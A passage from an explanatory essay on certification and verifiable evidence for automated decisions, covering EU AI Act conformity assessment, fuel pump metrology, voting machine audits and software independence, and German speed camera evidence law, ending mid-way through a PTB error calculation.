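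A better system would use more facts, but some of the conflict would remain. When fraud is more common in one group than another and prediction is imperfect, a score that is calibrated for both groups cannot also give honest people the same average score in each group and fraudulent people the same average score in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). An assessor can measure these properties, but someone still has to decide which matters most.

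Checking calibration also requires data on outcomes that organisations often don't collect. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and investigators who look only at high-scoring claims don't learn how much fraud they missed among the rest. To find out, they would need to investigate some low-scoring claims at random.

The main legal reply is that Huq's right gives individuals no way to challenge their own decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would model that challenge on due process. The claimant with a stranger's earnings in her file could get a wrong decision even though the system's scores are calibrated over all claims, and a right to calibration would not get her file corrected. Huq's argument works better against the narrower claim that a human decision is fairer simply because a human made it.

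### How a fuel pump gets and keeps its approval

Metrologists have a more developed version of system-level certification than either scholar describes. It consists of several checks by different people at different times, and each covers something that the others miss. For a fuel pump in the EU, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Who does it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | EU lawmakers, with technical detail from standards and guidance bodies | How much error to allow and how to protect the software |
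| Type examination | A notified body | The design documents and a specimen, which it compares with reference values |
| Production control | The maker under a notified body's supervision, or the notified body itself | Whether the pumps leaving the factory match the approved type |
| Periodic verification | National officials or bodies they authorise | Each pump in use, against a reference volume |
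| Market surveillance | National authorities | Whether pumps on the market comply with the law |
| Withdrawal | The maker, by choice or on an authority's order | Whether it must repair unsafe or inaccurate pumps, stop selling them or recall them |

The type examiner checks the pump's software against the EU's Measuring Instruments Directive, which requires that software critical to the measurement be identifiable and secure, and that evidence of any intervention remain available for a reasonable time. Connecting another device must not distort the result. Approving one specimen does not show that later pumps will match it, so a notified body also either audits the factory's quality system or tests finished pumps.

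Software updates are a weak point in system certification. In *Metrologische IT Teil II* (2017), an issue of the German metrology institute's journal PTB-Mitteilungen, a trade association for pump makers points out that the maker's declaration covers software loaded before sale, while national law governs later updates. Officials may have to decide whether a download is a repair or a modification, and how much checking it needs. If pumps fetch their own updates between customers, national authorities can't verify the process as it happens. The association had an interest in easier updates, but the difficulties are real for any certificate that covers software.

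### The same chain in the EU AI Act

The AI Act borrows much of this structure. It sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping, and it requires a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who carries out the assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the high-risk rules start later than lawmakers first planned:

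| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other seven listed areas, which include hiring, credit and public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

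If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority, rather than a notified body, assesses it. For some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment and delegates the work to notified bodies.

The row on hiring, credit and benefits matters most for this debate. The strongest case for certification relies on an independent tester, but for these decisions the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documents and declares that it complies. A borrower who is refused credit and told that the system "passed its conformity assessment" may therefore be hearing the provider's own opinion. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems, taking into account how well self-assessment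 works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Both routes depend on harmonised standards, which turn broad legal duties into technical requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management for AI providers, was published that month and that the others were still in development. Unlike fuel pump makers, who know the permitted error in advance, makers of benefits software do not yet have a harmonised standard for accuracy.

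The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A private lender can keep using a credit-scoring system from before December 2027 without meeting the new requirements, unless the system's design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

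The checks are weakest after a system goes into use. Providers must monitor their own systems, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on planning that monitoring. Market surveillance authorities can investigate and order a provider to fix or withdraw a system. A notified body's certificate also expires after at most four years for biometric systems and five for products. But a self-assessed benefits system has no equivalent of a fuel pump's annual inspection.

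### When a change requires a new assessment

A certificate describes the system that the assessor examined, but AI providers change their systems often. The AI Act therefore requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Systems that continue to learn can change without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance.

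CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might lower the shortlist cut-off, or retrain the system on last year's applications, which could change its accuracy for different groups. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

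A provider can affect whether later changes need a new assessment by describing many possible changes in the first one. This is sensible if it has tested them, but a vague description could let later versions avoid a proper check. CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

Another of CERRE's examples shows a problem with certifying systems one at a time. A hospital uses one system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its estimates now mean something different, so the alarm system may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and each may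 still have a valid assessment. The hospital would have to test the two together to find the fault.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and have its leaders review the results. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation does these things. The certificate applies to this management system and does not directly show whether a particular model's decisions are right.

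The benefits agency with a 2 percent error rate could get this certificate. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the certifier would look at how the agency finds and handles errors rather than decide the claims again. To avoid confusion, the international rules for certifiers forbid organisations to put a management-system mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

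*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes controls, which check procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for management processes that does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. The paper's own checks for the Act include tests, such as attacking a system to find weaknesses and comparing its confidence with its actual performance, but all seven checks on human oversight are controls. An assessor could therefore confirm that staff can override the system without finding out whether they ever do so when it is wrong.

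A management certificate still has some value, because an organisation that keeps records and investigates complaints is probably more likely to notice a fault. Outside audits of AI have a mixed record, though, and a bank that buys a credit-scoring system from a certified company still needs to know the system's error rates for people like its own applicants.

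## Voting machines: evidence that does not depend on the software

A bank can check a certified credit-scoring system by comparing its scores with how borrowers repay. The secret ballot prevents a similar comparison between a voting machine's records and how each person voted, and it also leaves voters unable to back up a complaint. Some election researchers and Germany's constitutional court therefore want evidence of who won that people can check without trusting the machine, rather than relying on certification or voters' complaints.

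### The German judgment on Nedap's machines

The German case arose from the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the national parliament. About two million people voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). A voter pressed keys next to a picture of the ballot paper, and the machine stored the vote on a removable memory module. When the polls closed, the machine counted the votes and displayed or printed the totals. It did not print each vote for the voter to check.

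The machines had gone through checks much like those for a fuel pump. The PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, examined samples, and the Interior Ministry approved the types and authorised their use in the election. The manufacturer declared that each machine matched the approved sample. The manufacturer or the local authority then had to check that each machine worked, and polling staff had to make sure its counters were at zero before voting began.

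Two people challenged the election, arguing that the public had no way to find a miscount, though they did not point to one. The ministry had refused to release the PTB's test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Each machine could print a checksum, a code calculated from its software, for officials to compare with the approved version's checksum. But the machine's own software calculated the code, so a manipulated program might print the expected one.

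The ministry replied that official testing took the place of public scrutiny here. Observers could still check that only registered voters voted, and that the machine had recorded as many votes as there were voters. The Bundestag, which rules first on objections to its own election, agreed, reasoning that people could presume a system worked if it had passed a special examination. It added that officials could print all the stored votes as ballot papers and count them by hand.

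The court held that this was not enough. It reasoned that democracy, a republic and the rule of law all require elections to be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably, without expert knowledge. Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters can't show whether the machine gave the votes to the right parties. Neither can recounting the stored votes, because if the machine falsified a vote when storing it, the printed copy would be false too.

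Official testing of sample machines was not enough, because trust in the result had to rest on what citizens could verify for themselves. The court also worried that one change to a program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas faking a large number of paper ballots takes a lot of work and risks discovery. Publishing the source code would not have helped much, because only specialists could have judged it, and they would have done so long before the election. Even a voter who trusted them completely would not know what the machine in her polling station did with her vote.

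The court's reasoning is only partly about accuracy. Even if the PTB's tests had been perfect, citizens would have had to rely on the PTB. The court rejected that reliance because it saw oversight of elections as a task for citizens themselves, though someone who cares only about getting the right winner could reasonably accept it.

The court considered several reasons for making an exception and rejected them all. A machine can let a voter privately check a record of her own vote without breaking ballot secrecy. The constitution does not require results on election night, and hand counts usually produced preliminary results within hours. The public cannot fully observe postal voting either, but the court accepted that exception because it lets more people vote.

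The judgment struck down the regulation that governed voting computers but did not ban the computers themselves. It described designs that could be acceptable. A machine could print each vote for the voter to check and keep the paper for a recount, or a scanner could read ballots that voters had marked by hand.

The election result nevertheless stood. The court weighed the violation against the interest in keeping an elected parliament in place. It saw no sign that the machines had failed or that anyone had manipulated them, so it considered any effect on the seats marginal at most. The violation was also unintentional, and the law had been unclear. One of the complainants had objected that it was unfair to ask for signs of manipulation, since the machines' design made manipulation impossible to prove. The court's own finding that the machines could not produce reliable evidence either way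 supported his objection. But rerunning the election in the affected areas more than three years later would not have recovered the original votes.

### Software independence

Three years before the German judgment, the American researchers Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a more technical rule. They called a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed error in its software can't change the outcome without leaving some way to detect the change. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also quotes their stricter version, *strong* software independence, which requires that officials can also correct the wrong outcome without holding the election again.

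The Nedap machines fail both versions. If the software recorded a vote for one party as a vote for another, no other record would show it. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner can pass both, because a hand count can reveal the scanner's mistake and establish the right result. Some cryptographic systems pass only the weaker version. In those systems, a voter can prove that her vote was recorded wrongly, but officials would have to rerun the election to correct the error (Eldridge, 2018, *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections*).

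The United States adopted the basic principle in February 2021, in version 2.0 of its voluntary guidelines for voting systems. The definition sounds simple, but it leaves open what counts as detection. Jamroga and colleagues make it more precise by including the audit. Let v be the votes that people cast and S the correct software. In their stronger formulation, the following must hold for every altered program S′ and every run E′ of it on those votes:

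result(E′) is a result that S could have produced from v, or audit(E′) = F

Here F means that the audit has found the outcome wrong, so a system can be software-independent with one audit and not with another. If the only audit that would find the error is too expensive or has no basis in law, we learn little about a real election by calling the system software-independent. Jamroga and colleagues also notice that the original definition has no penalty for false alarms, so a system that rejected every result, right or wrong, would satisfy it.

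A voter who sees that a machine printed the wrong name has detected an error, but she may not be able to convince anyone else. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, therefore propose two further properties. A voting system is *contestable* if, whenever a software error changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is right, even if the software malfunctioned.

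Unlike case-level contestability, the first property belongs to a whole voting system and concerns evidence that everyone can see. Defensibility has no obvious counterpart in the debate over individual appeals. It protects officials and the rightful winner against false claims that the machines were rigged.

In 2006, Sarasota County, Florida, used a voting system with neither property. Its touchscreen machines recorded no vote for the US House of Representatives from about 15 percent of voters, far more than deliberate abstention can plausibly explain. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) reports that some researchers blamed a confusing screen layout and others suspected that the machines had failed. The missing votes probably decided the contest. The machines had not kept enough evidence to establish the cause or what the voters wanted, so neither candidate's supporters could prove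 their case.

Appel and colleagues classify the main American systems roughly as follows:

| How people vote | Software-independent? | Contestable and defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen with no paper record | No | No |
| Touchscreen, printer and ballot box in one machine | No | No |
| Touchscreen that prints a ballot for a separate scanner | Can be | No |
| Hand-marked paper ballot, scanned and then audited | Yes | Yes |

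The second row is the most surprising, because these machines do produce paper. But their software also controls the paper's path, so a hacked machine could print an extra vote on the ballot after the voter last sees it. Researchers don't all agree with this classification. Eldridge, following Rivest, counts any system as strongly software-independent if it keeps a paper record that voters can check and officials can recount.

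### The case against relying on certification

In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner built on software independence to propose "evidence-based elections", in which officials should find the real winner and also give the public convincing evidence that they have. Eldridge quotes their summary, "Evidence = auditability + auditing". A strongly software-independent voting system provides the auditability. The auditing consists of a compliance audit, which checks that officials have protected the ballots, and a risk-limiting audit, which checks the reported winner against those ballots.

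According to Eldridge, Stark and Wagner think American certification makes voting systems more expensive without doing much to make results easier to verify. Local governments therefore put off replacing obsolete machines. The initial cost of certification also discourages new suppliers, which can leave the existing ones with too much influence over their regulator. Stark and Wagner would instead require local officials to carry out both kinds of audit, which would give them a reason to buy equipment that makes auditing cheap.

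Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, cite estimates that even very good commercial software has between 100 and 1,000 bugs per million lines. Voting machines often run on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, which has about 27 million lines. At that rate, Linux would have between 2,700 and 27,000 bugs, not counting those in the voting software. Only a small share of bugs help an attacker, but one may be enough. Machines kept off the internet are still exposed, because officials have to load new candidates and contests before every election, usually from a memory card or USB stick, which can carry malicious software.

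In 2007 California commissioned a review of the voting systems that it had certified. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the reviewers found "serious design flaws" in all of them, as well as specific weaknesses that attackers could use to change results. The review did not show that anyone had stolen an election, but it did show that certification had failed to keep seriously flawed systems out of use.

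Defenders of certification reasonably reply that some problems have to be found before people vote. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) runs the federal certification programme, which is voluntary for states, although many require it by law. The EAC's *Overview of Testing and Certification In The United States* (2025) explains that the programme tests a system's capabilities, accessibility and security. An audit that confirms the right winner does not help a blind voter who could not use the machine, and an audit cannot recover lost votes. In Carteret County, North Carolina, a programming error in 2004 permanently lost more than 4,000 votes, enough to cast doubt on the outcome of a statewide contest.

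A better test before the election might have caught the Carteret error, and a paper record would have made it much less serious. Two years later, officials in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, set up their scanners incorrectly for a primary election, and the machines miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and reported the wrong winner in two. The county auditor ordered a hand recount, which corrected the results. Benaloh and colleagues warn that similar errors may have changed other elections without anyone noticing, since a paper record helps only if someone checks it.

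Scanners are usually very accurate. Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 election for the US Senate, the machine count of 2.4 million votes agreed with the hand recount to within 0.01 percent. But 0.01 percent of 2.4 million is 240 votes, and the contest was extremely close. Al Franken won in the recount, largely because people read some ballots differently from the machines. Even a correct certification that the scanners were 99.99 percent accurate would not have established who won.

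Jamroga and colleagues argue that officials should still test the code because that helps an election run smoothly, but that confidence in the outcome should not depend on how good the tests were. This limited role for testing seems about right. Certification can also support the audits. The 2021 guidelines require a voting system to be software-independent, so the certifier checks that the machine will produce evidence to audit. However, the value of this check depends on how software independence is defined. In 2020 Appel and colleagues found that no EAC-certified ballot-marking device was contestable or defensible.

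### Auditing a 55 to 45 result

A risk-limiting audit uses a random sample of paper ballots to decide whether officials can safely stop checking. The *risk limit* is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5 percent, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting the outcome if the reported winner actually lost. "Outcome" here means who won, so the audit can succeed even if the reported totals are slightly off.

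The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit, in which officials draw ballots at random and read them, without needing to know how the machine read each one. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, presents the best-known method, which *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) calls the simplest and most widely tried method for risk-limiting audits.

Suppose a county reports that Reed beat Shaw by 55 percent to 45. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 each time they draw a ballot for Reed and by 0.9 each time they draw one for Shaw. They stop and confirm Reed's win when the number reaches 20.

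These figures come from comparing the reported result with a tie. A ballot for Reed is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely if the report is right as it is if the candidates tied, and a ballot for Shaw is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. The threshold is 1 divided by the risk limit, or 1/0.05 = 20. Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2022), in *PROVIDENCE*, give the general formula. In this example, after n ballots with k for Reed, the number is:

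1.1^k × 0.9^(n − k)

If the first five ballots are for Reed, Reed, Shaw, Reed and Shaw, the number moves from 1 to 1.1, 1.21, 1.09, 1.20 and 1.08. Five ballots hardly change it, but a small advantage builds up over hundreds. The table compares a county where Reed really has 55 percent of the paper ballots with one where the machines were wrong and Reed has only 48 percent. It assumes that each sample has exactly the same vote shares as the ballots as a whole.

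| Ballots drawn | Number if Reed really has 55% | Number if Reed really has 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| 600 | 20.2 | 0.004 |

When the reported result is right, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. The natural logarithm of the number grows by an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005, with each ballot, and the logarithm has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.005 gives 600. Samples vary, so some audits will stop much earlier and others much later.

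In a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.1 or by 0.9, which average to 1. This is like a gambler starting with $1 and repeatedly betting a tenth of her money on a fair coin. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the game would be worth more than her original $1. The 5 percent guarantee comes from this limit. If Reed actually lost, the odds are worse than fair, so the chance of wrongly confirming the win is even smaller.

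If the number doesn't reach 20, the auditors draw more ballots. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result if the two differ. As long as the paper ballots and the hand count are accurate, the audit can't overturn a correct outcome, because only a full count can change it. For example, suppose Reed actually won with 51 percent. The number would tend to shrink, since the ballots would look more like a tie than a 55 percent win. The county might have to count every ballot by hand, but it would find that Reed had won.

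The sample size depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on how many people voted. Six hundred ballots are enough on average for a county of 50,000 voters or a state of five million. Close contests need many more ballots. The same calculation gives about 15,000 for a reported result of 51 to 49.

A more efficient method, the ballot-comparison audit, checks each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. Appel and colleagues estimate that at a 5 percent risk limit, the number of ballots to check is about 7 divided by the margin, if the machine's results are accurate. For Reed's 10-point win, that would be 7/0.10, or 70 ballots. With many voting systems, however, officials can't match the machine's records to individual paper ballots.

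Officials also don't usually draw one ballot at a time, because every draw can mean finding and unsealing another storage box. Broadrick and colleagues point out that officials prefer large rounds, partly to avoid a sample that misleadingly shows the loser ahead. In the first 100 ballots from Reed's 55 to 45 win, Shaw would have about a 13 percent chance of leading. That would not affect the audit's guarantee, but it could bring bad publicity. Georgia and Virginia have used ballot-polling audits statewide, and Rhode Island tried Broadrick and colleagues' method on an election in 2021.

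The full hand count is what metrologists would call the reference value, and officials use the audit to decide when they can safely skip it. The audit's guarantee protects a single shared result, so it does not extend to a benefits agency, where each of 100,000 claimants has a separate outcome.

### Looking after the paper

All of this assumes that the paper ballots are right. If someone has added, removed or replaced ballots, even a perfect hand count will give the wrong answer, and Appel and Stark warn that the audit could then replace a correct winner with an incorrect one. Evidence-based elections therefore also need a compliance audit. Jamroga and colleagues describe what one might involve. Before opening a box of ballots, auditors compare its seal with a photograph taken at the polling place. If the seal has been disturbed, they interview everyone who had custody of the box, look for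 forged ballots, and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in.

American practice has often fallen short. About three quarters of voters in the 2016 presidential election used systems that produced a paper record for the voter to check. But *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) found that no state had adequate rules to protect that paper and prove it had been protected. At the time of the election, no state required enough manual checking of the paper to confirm the results. By 2020, four states required risk-limiting audits by law, according to Appel and Stark.

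Audits also need to happen before results are certified. Free Speech For People (2025), a campaign group, examined the audits in seven swing states after the November 2024 election. It found that Michigan certifies its elections from the computer totals and audits the paper months later. By August 2025, the state had not published its statewide audit report. The group has an interest in finding weaknesses, but this order is a serious problem regardless, because a risk-limiting audit is supposed to correct a wrong result before it becomes final.

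### How one voter can check her own ballot

A voter can learn from a risk-limiting audit that the right candidate probably won, but not whether officials counted her own ballot. End-to-end verification is meant to let her find out while keeping her ballot secret. Bernhard and colleagues divide it into three checks. The voter can check that the system recorded her choice correctly, and later that her recorded vote is among those that officials will count. Anyone can then check that officials counted those votes correctly.

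For example, in a system called Prêt à Voter, each ballot lists the candidates in a different random order. Suppose a voter's ballot lists Shaw, Reed and Lopez, in that order, and she marks the second box. She then detaches the list of names and destroys it. The remaining half shows her mark, a serial number and an encrypted code for the order of the names. She keeps a copy as a receipt. Since other ballots have other orders, the receipt doesn't reveal her vote to a vote buyer or an abusive partner. After the election, she looks up the serial number in a public list and checks that the mark is still in the second box.

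She also needs to know that the encrypted code matches the order of the names she saw. If the code listed Reed first and Shaw second, her vote would go to Shaw. In vVote, a version used in the Australian state of Victoria in 2014, a voter could challenge a blank ballot before using it. The system then had to reveal the order encrypted in the code, which the voter could compare with the printed list. She then had to take a new ballot, because the revealed order would have revealed her vote if she had used the old one.

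A cheating system can't predict which ballots voters will challenge. If 5 percent of the ballots were wrong, 60 random challenges would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Finally, the system publishes mathematical proofs that the totals follow from the encrypted votes, and anyone can check those proofs with software they choose.

These systems have had little use in public elections. vVote took only 1,121 votes, and Takoma Park, Maryland, used a related system, Scantegrity, in two municipal elections. Officials may also be unable to repair a fault after discovering it. Appel and colleagues note that if challenges showed that someone had tampered with Prêt à Voter's blank ballots, a recount might not establish the true result.

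It is also doubtful whether end-to-end verification would satisfy Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht. Most voters could compare a receipt with a public list, but they would need an expert to explain why the proofs should convince them. The court left open whether any method other than those it described could meet its standard.

A voter who finds her receipt missing from the public list may still have trouble getting anyone to act, because officials may suspect that she forged it. Bernhard and colleagues call a system *collection-accountable* if it gives her evidence that would convince an independent party, for example a paper receipt that forensic experts can authenticate. The approach also depends on enough people checking.

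### Printed ballots that voters don't read

Ballot-marking devices require much less of the voter. She makes her choices on a touchscreen, the device prints a ballot, and she reads it before putting it into a scanner. If everyone read the printout carefully, hackers would find it hard to change many votes unnoticed. Researchers have therefore studied how carefully people read it.

Richard DeMillo and colleagues watched voters in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a primary election in May 2018. Appel and Stark report that 47 percent did not look at their printed ballot and that the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. The ballot had 18 contests, so they spent about a fifth of a second on each. The researchers also showed voters an unmarked copy of the ballot immediately after they voted. Appel writes in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* that most did not notice when contests were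 wrong or missing.

A second group of researchers, led by Matthew Bernhard, set up a mock polling place with devices that changed one vote on every printed ballot. Appel and colleagues report that only 6.6 percent of voters told a poll worker that something was wrong. People may check less carefully when nothing depends on the result, so this figure could be too low for a real election. But in the real election in Gatlinburg, almost half of the voters didn't look at their printed ballots.

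Appel and Stark show why a low rate of checking doesn't protect the result, even though voters who notice errors amount to a random check on the machines. Suppose 100,000 people in a county vote on these devices, 54,000 for Reed and 46,000 for Shaw. A hacked program switches 5,000 of Reed's votes to Shaw. Seven percent of the affected voters, or 350 people, notice and get a new ballot. The other 4,650 switched votes go into the ballot box, and Shaw wins by 50,650 to 49,350.

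A risk-limiting audit would not help, because the paper ballots now show that Shaw won. The scanners have counted them correctly, so a full hand count would confirm the wrong winner.

The only warning is complaints from about 1 voter in 285, and none of these voters can prove that the device changed her vote. By the time she holds the printout, the screen normally no longer shows her choices, and even if it did, a hacked device could change the screen to match the paper. Nobody else was allowed to see what she pressed. Filming herself would break the secrecy of the ballot and is illegal in most of the United States. She may also wonder whether she pressed the wrong name, as voters sometimes do.

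If officials cancelled the election whenever 1 voter in 285 complained, a small group of dishonest voters could overturn any result they disliked. Officials could examine the devices for malicious software, but finding none would not prove that the devices had worked properly. Even if they found some, they could not work out from the paper records who had really won, so they would have to hold the election again.

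A benefit claimant whose file wrongly includes someone else's earnings can at least bring her payslips as evidence. A voter has no comparable evidence, and a stronger right to complain would not provide it.

More testing doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Officials can enter test votes before the election and check the printouts, but hacked software can print votes correctly during a test and incorrectly afterwards. Testing some devices at random on election day makes this harder. But *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) calculates that such tests can't reliably find a fault large enough to change an outcome, partly because voters can use the devices in an enormous number of ways. A fault might appear only when someone changes a choice or uses a particular language. The paper also concludes that watching for an unusual number of voters who ask for a new ballot can't reliably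 reveal such a fault.

This evidence also weakens one part of the German judgment. The court suggested that a machine could be acceptable if it printed each vote for the voter to check. The Interior Ministry had objected that such a record would come from the same machine that people distrusted. The experiments suggest that this objection was right, although the ministry was using it to defend machines with no paper record. The court's other suggestion, ballots that voters mark by hand and a scanner reads, is much stronger because voters may still make mistakes but software can't change what they mark.

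Appel and colleagues would therefore have everyone who can mark a ballot by hand do so. Some voters have disabilities that make this difficult or impossible. Federal law requires that people be able to vote privately and independently, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) notes that some advocates see ballot-marking devices as a way to meet that requirement. Limiting the devices to people who need them would protect the outcome in most contests. If only 2,000 people in Reed's county used them, switching all their votes would change the margin by at most 4,000, which is less than Reed's lead of 8,000. But those 2,000 voters would still have no way to prove that a device had changed their votes, and a blind voter might not be able to read the printout without trusting another machine.

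## Speed cameras: can a driver test a certified measurement?

A driver accused of speeding has more evidence to examine than a voter who doubts a voting machine. The camera has stored a photograph of the car and its measured speed, and ballot secrecy doesn't restrict the driver's access to that record. But the measurement can't be repeated exactly, so the driver can only check what the camera stored. German courts and engineers have argued for years over whether cameras must keep their raw measurement data and whether those data could ever count against a certified result.

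### How a camera's reading becomes proof

German courts treat a reading from an approved camera as the product of a *standardised measurement procedure*. The leading decision is Bundesgerichtshof (1997), in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, dealt with police laser guns. A procedure is standardised if rules fix its conditions and steps so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. Courts usually accept that a camera qualifies once the PTB has approved its type. According to Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023), if officials used a verified camera as its manual requires, the trial court does not have to examine how the camera works, and its judgment need only state the procedure, the speed and the amount deducted for possible error.

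That deduction matches the error the law allows. According to the PTB's *Wie verlässlich ist der nachträgliche Schätzwert („Plausibilisierung“) bei der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung?* (2018), a camera is allowed to be off by up to 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h and by 3 percent above that. Officials subtract the full amount from every reading. In the 2023 case, the local court convicted a driver of doing at least 92 km/h, which was 22 km/h over the speed limit, so the camera had presumably shown 95. As long as a camera's error stays within the allowed range, the deduction ensures that no driver is penalized for it. The dispute is about larger errors, which the deduction does not cover.

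Under the doctrine, courts presume that a measurement is correct unless the driver gives concrete grounds for doubt. A general claim that the camera malfunctioned is not enough. The president of Saarland's higher regional court has given examples of what might be enough: a photograph that suggests a mix-up between two cars, an operator who ignored the manual, or a driver who looked at the speedometer right after the flash. The rule has a good practical reason, since local courts would otherwise have to re-examine the same technology for every €70 fine.

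But the rule can also keep a driver from challenging a wrong measurement. The court will look into an error only if the driver can point to signs of it, and those signs may be in readings that the camera has deleted.

### The Saarland ruling

In June 2016 a laser camera in Friedrichsthal, a small town in Saarland, recorded a man driving 27 km/h over the limit after the deduction. The authority fined him €100. The camera, a Jenoptik TraffiStar S350, times laser pulses that bounce off a car, converts the times into distances, and computes the speed from how the distances change. The man's lawyer asked for the raw data and received the stored file, but the expert he hired reported that the file did not allow even a rough independent check. The local court refused to hear expert evidence on that point. The man's appeal failed because he had not named a concrete error.

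Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (2019) overturned the conviction. The state's constitutional court accepted that the camera used a standardised procedure, that the PTB tests cameras with great care, and that errors are extremely rare. But it held that a fair trial includes an effective defence. If a court may rely on a reading without examining it, the driver must be free to look for reasons to doubt it. So a court could not convict on such a reading if the driver objected to it and complained that the raw data were missing, even if he gave no further reason.

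The court had heard three experts. Alexander Ratschko of the PTB described several hundred hours of testing under varying temperature, humidity and electromagnetic interference. The tests included 21,121 measurements at the PTB's two reference sites, and those measurements confirmed that the camera stayed within its limits. Ratschko said that only such a site, with its independent reference value, could show whether a camera measured correctly. Johannes Priester, an engineer from Saarbrücken, replied that no test can cover interference from technology that does not exist yet. Andreas Schütze, a professor of measurement technology at Saarland University, agreed that unforeseen conditions could cause gross errors.

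Priester and Schütze both said they could check a reading from its raw data without knowing Jenoptik's secret algorithm, but they would first need recordings of several other passes to model how the camera behaves. Ratschko did not dispute this. German law also allows the camera to be re-tested later on request. The experts agreed that a re-test could confirm the disputed reading only if the tester recreated the traffic and weather exactly, which is impossible.

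The court compared the missing readings to a blood sample. Nobody would accept a laboratory that destroyed a suspect's blood straight after the analysis because its results are usually right. But the comparison overstates what raw data can offer. A second laboratory can measure the blood again with different equipment. Stored laser readings are closer to the first laboratory's printout, because the car has already passed and its speed at that moment can't be measured again.

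### The PTB's reliability calculation

Earlier versions of the TraffiStar software stored the position and time of the first and last laser readings. Experts sometimes used these two points to calculate the speed themselves. If the result was lower than the certified speed, drivers presented it as the better figure. In a 2018 paper, the PTB explains why it considers this estimate useless.

The camera takes many distance readings and fits a straight line through them. The slope of the line is the speed. Each reading is slightly off, some too high and some too low, but the errors largely cancel out across the whole line. An estimate from only the first and last readings doesn't average out the errors this way, so if the last reading is a little too far along, the speed comes out too high.

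Suppose that a single distance reading has a standard deviation of σ, and that the camera takes N readings at equal intervals of Δ seconds. The speed from the first and last readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ / ((N − 1)Δ). The speed from the fitted line has a standard deviation of √12 × σ / (Δ√(N(N² − 1))). Dividing the first by the second gives the PTB's factor F, the number of times more widely the estimate scatters:

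F = √( N(N + 1) / (6(N − 1)) )

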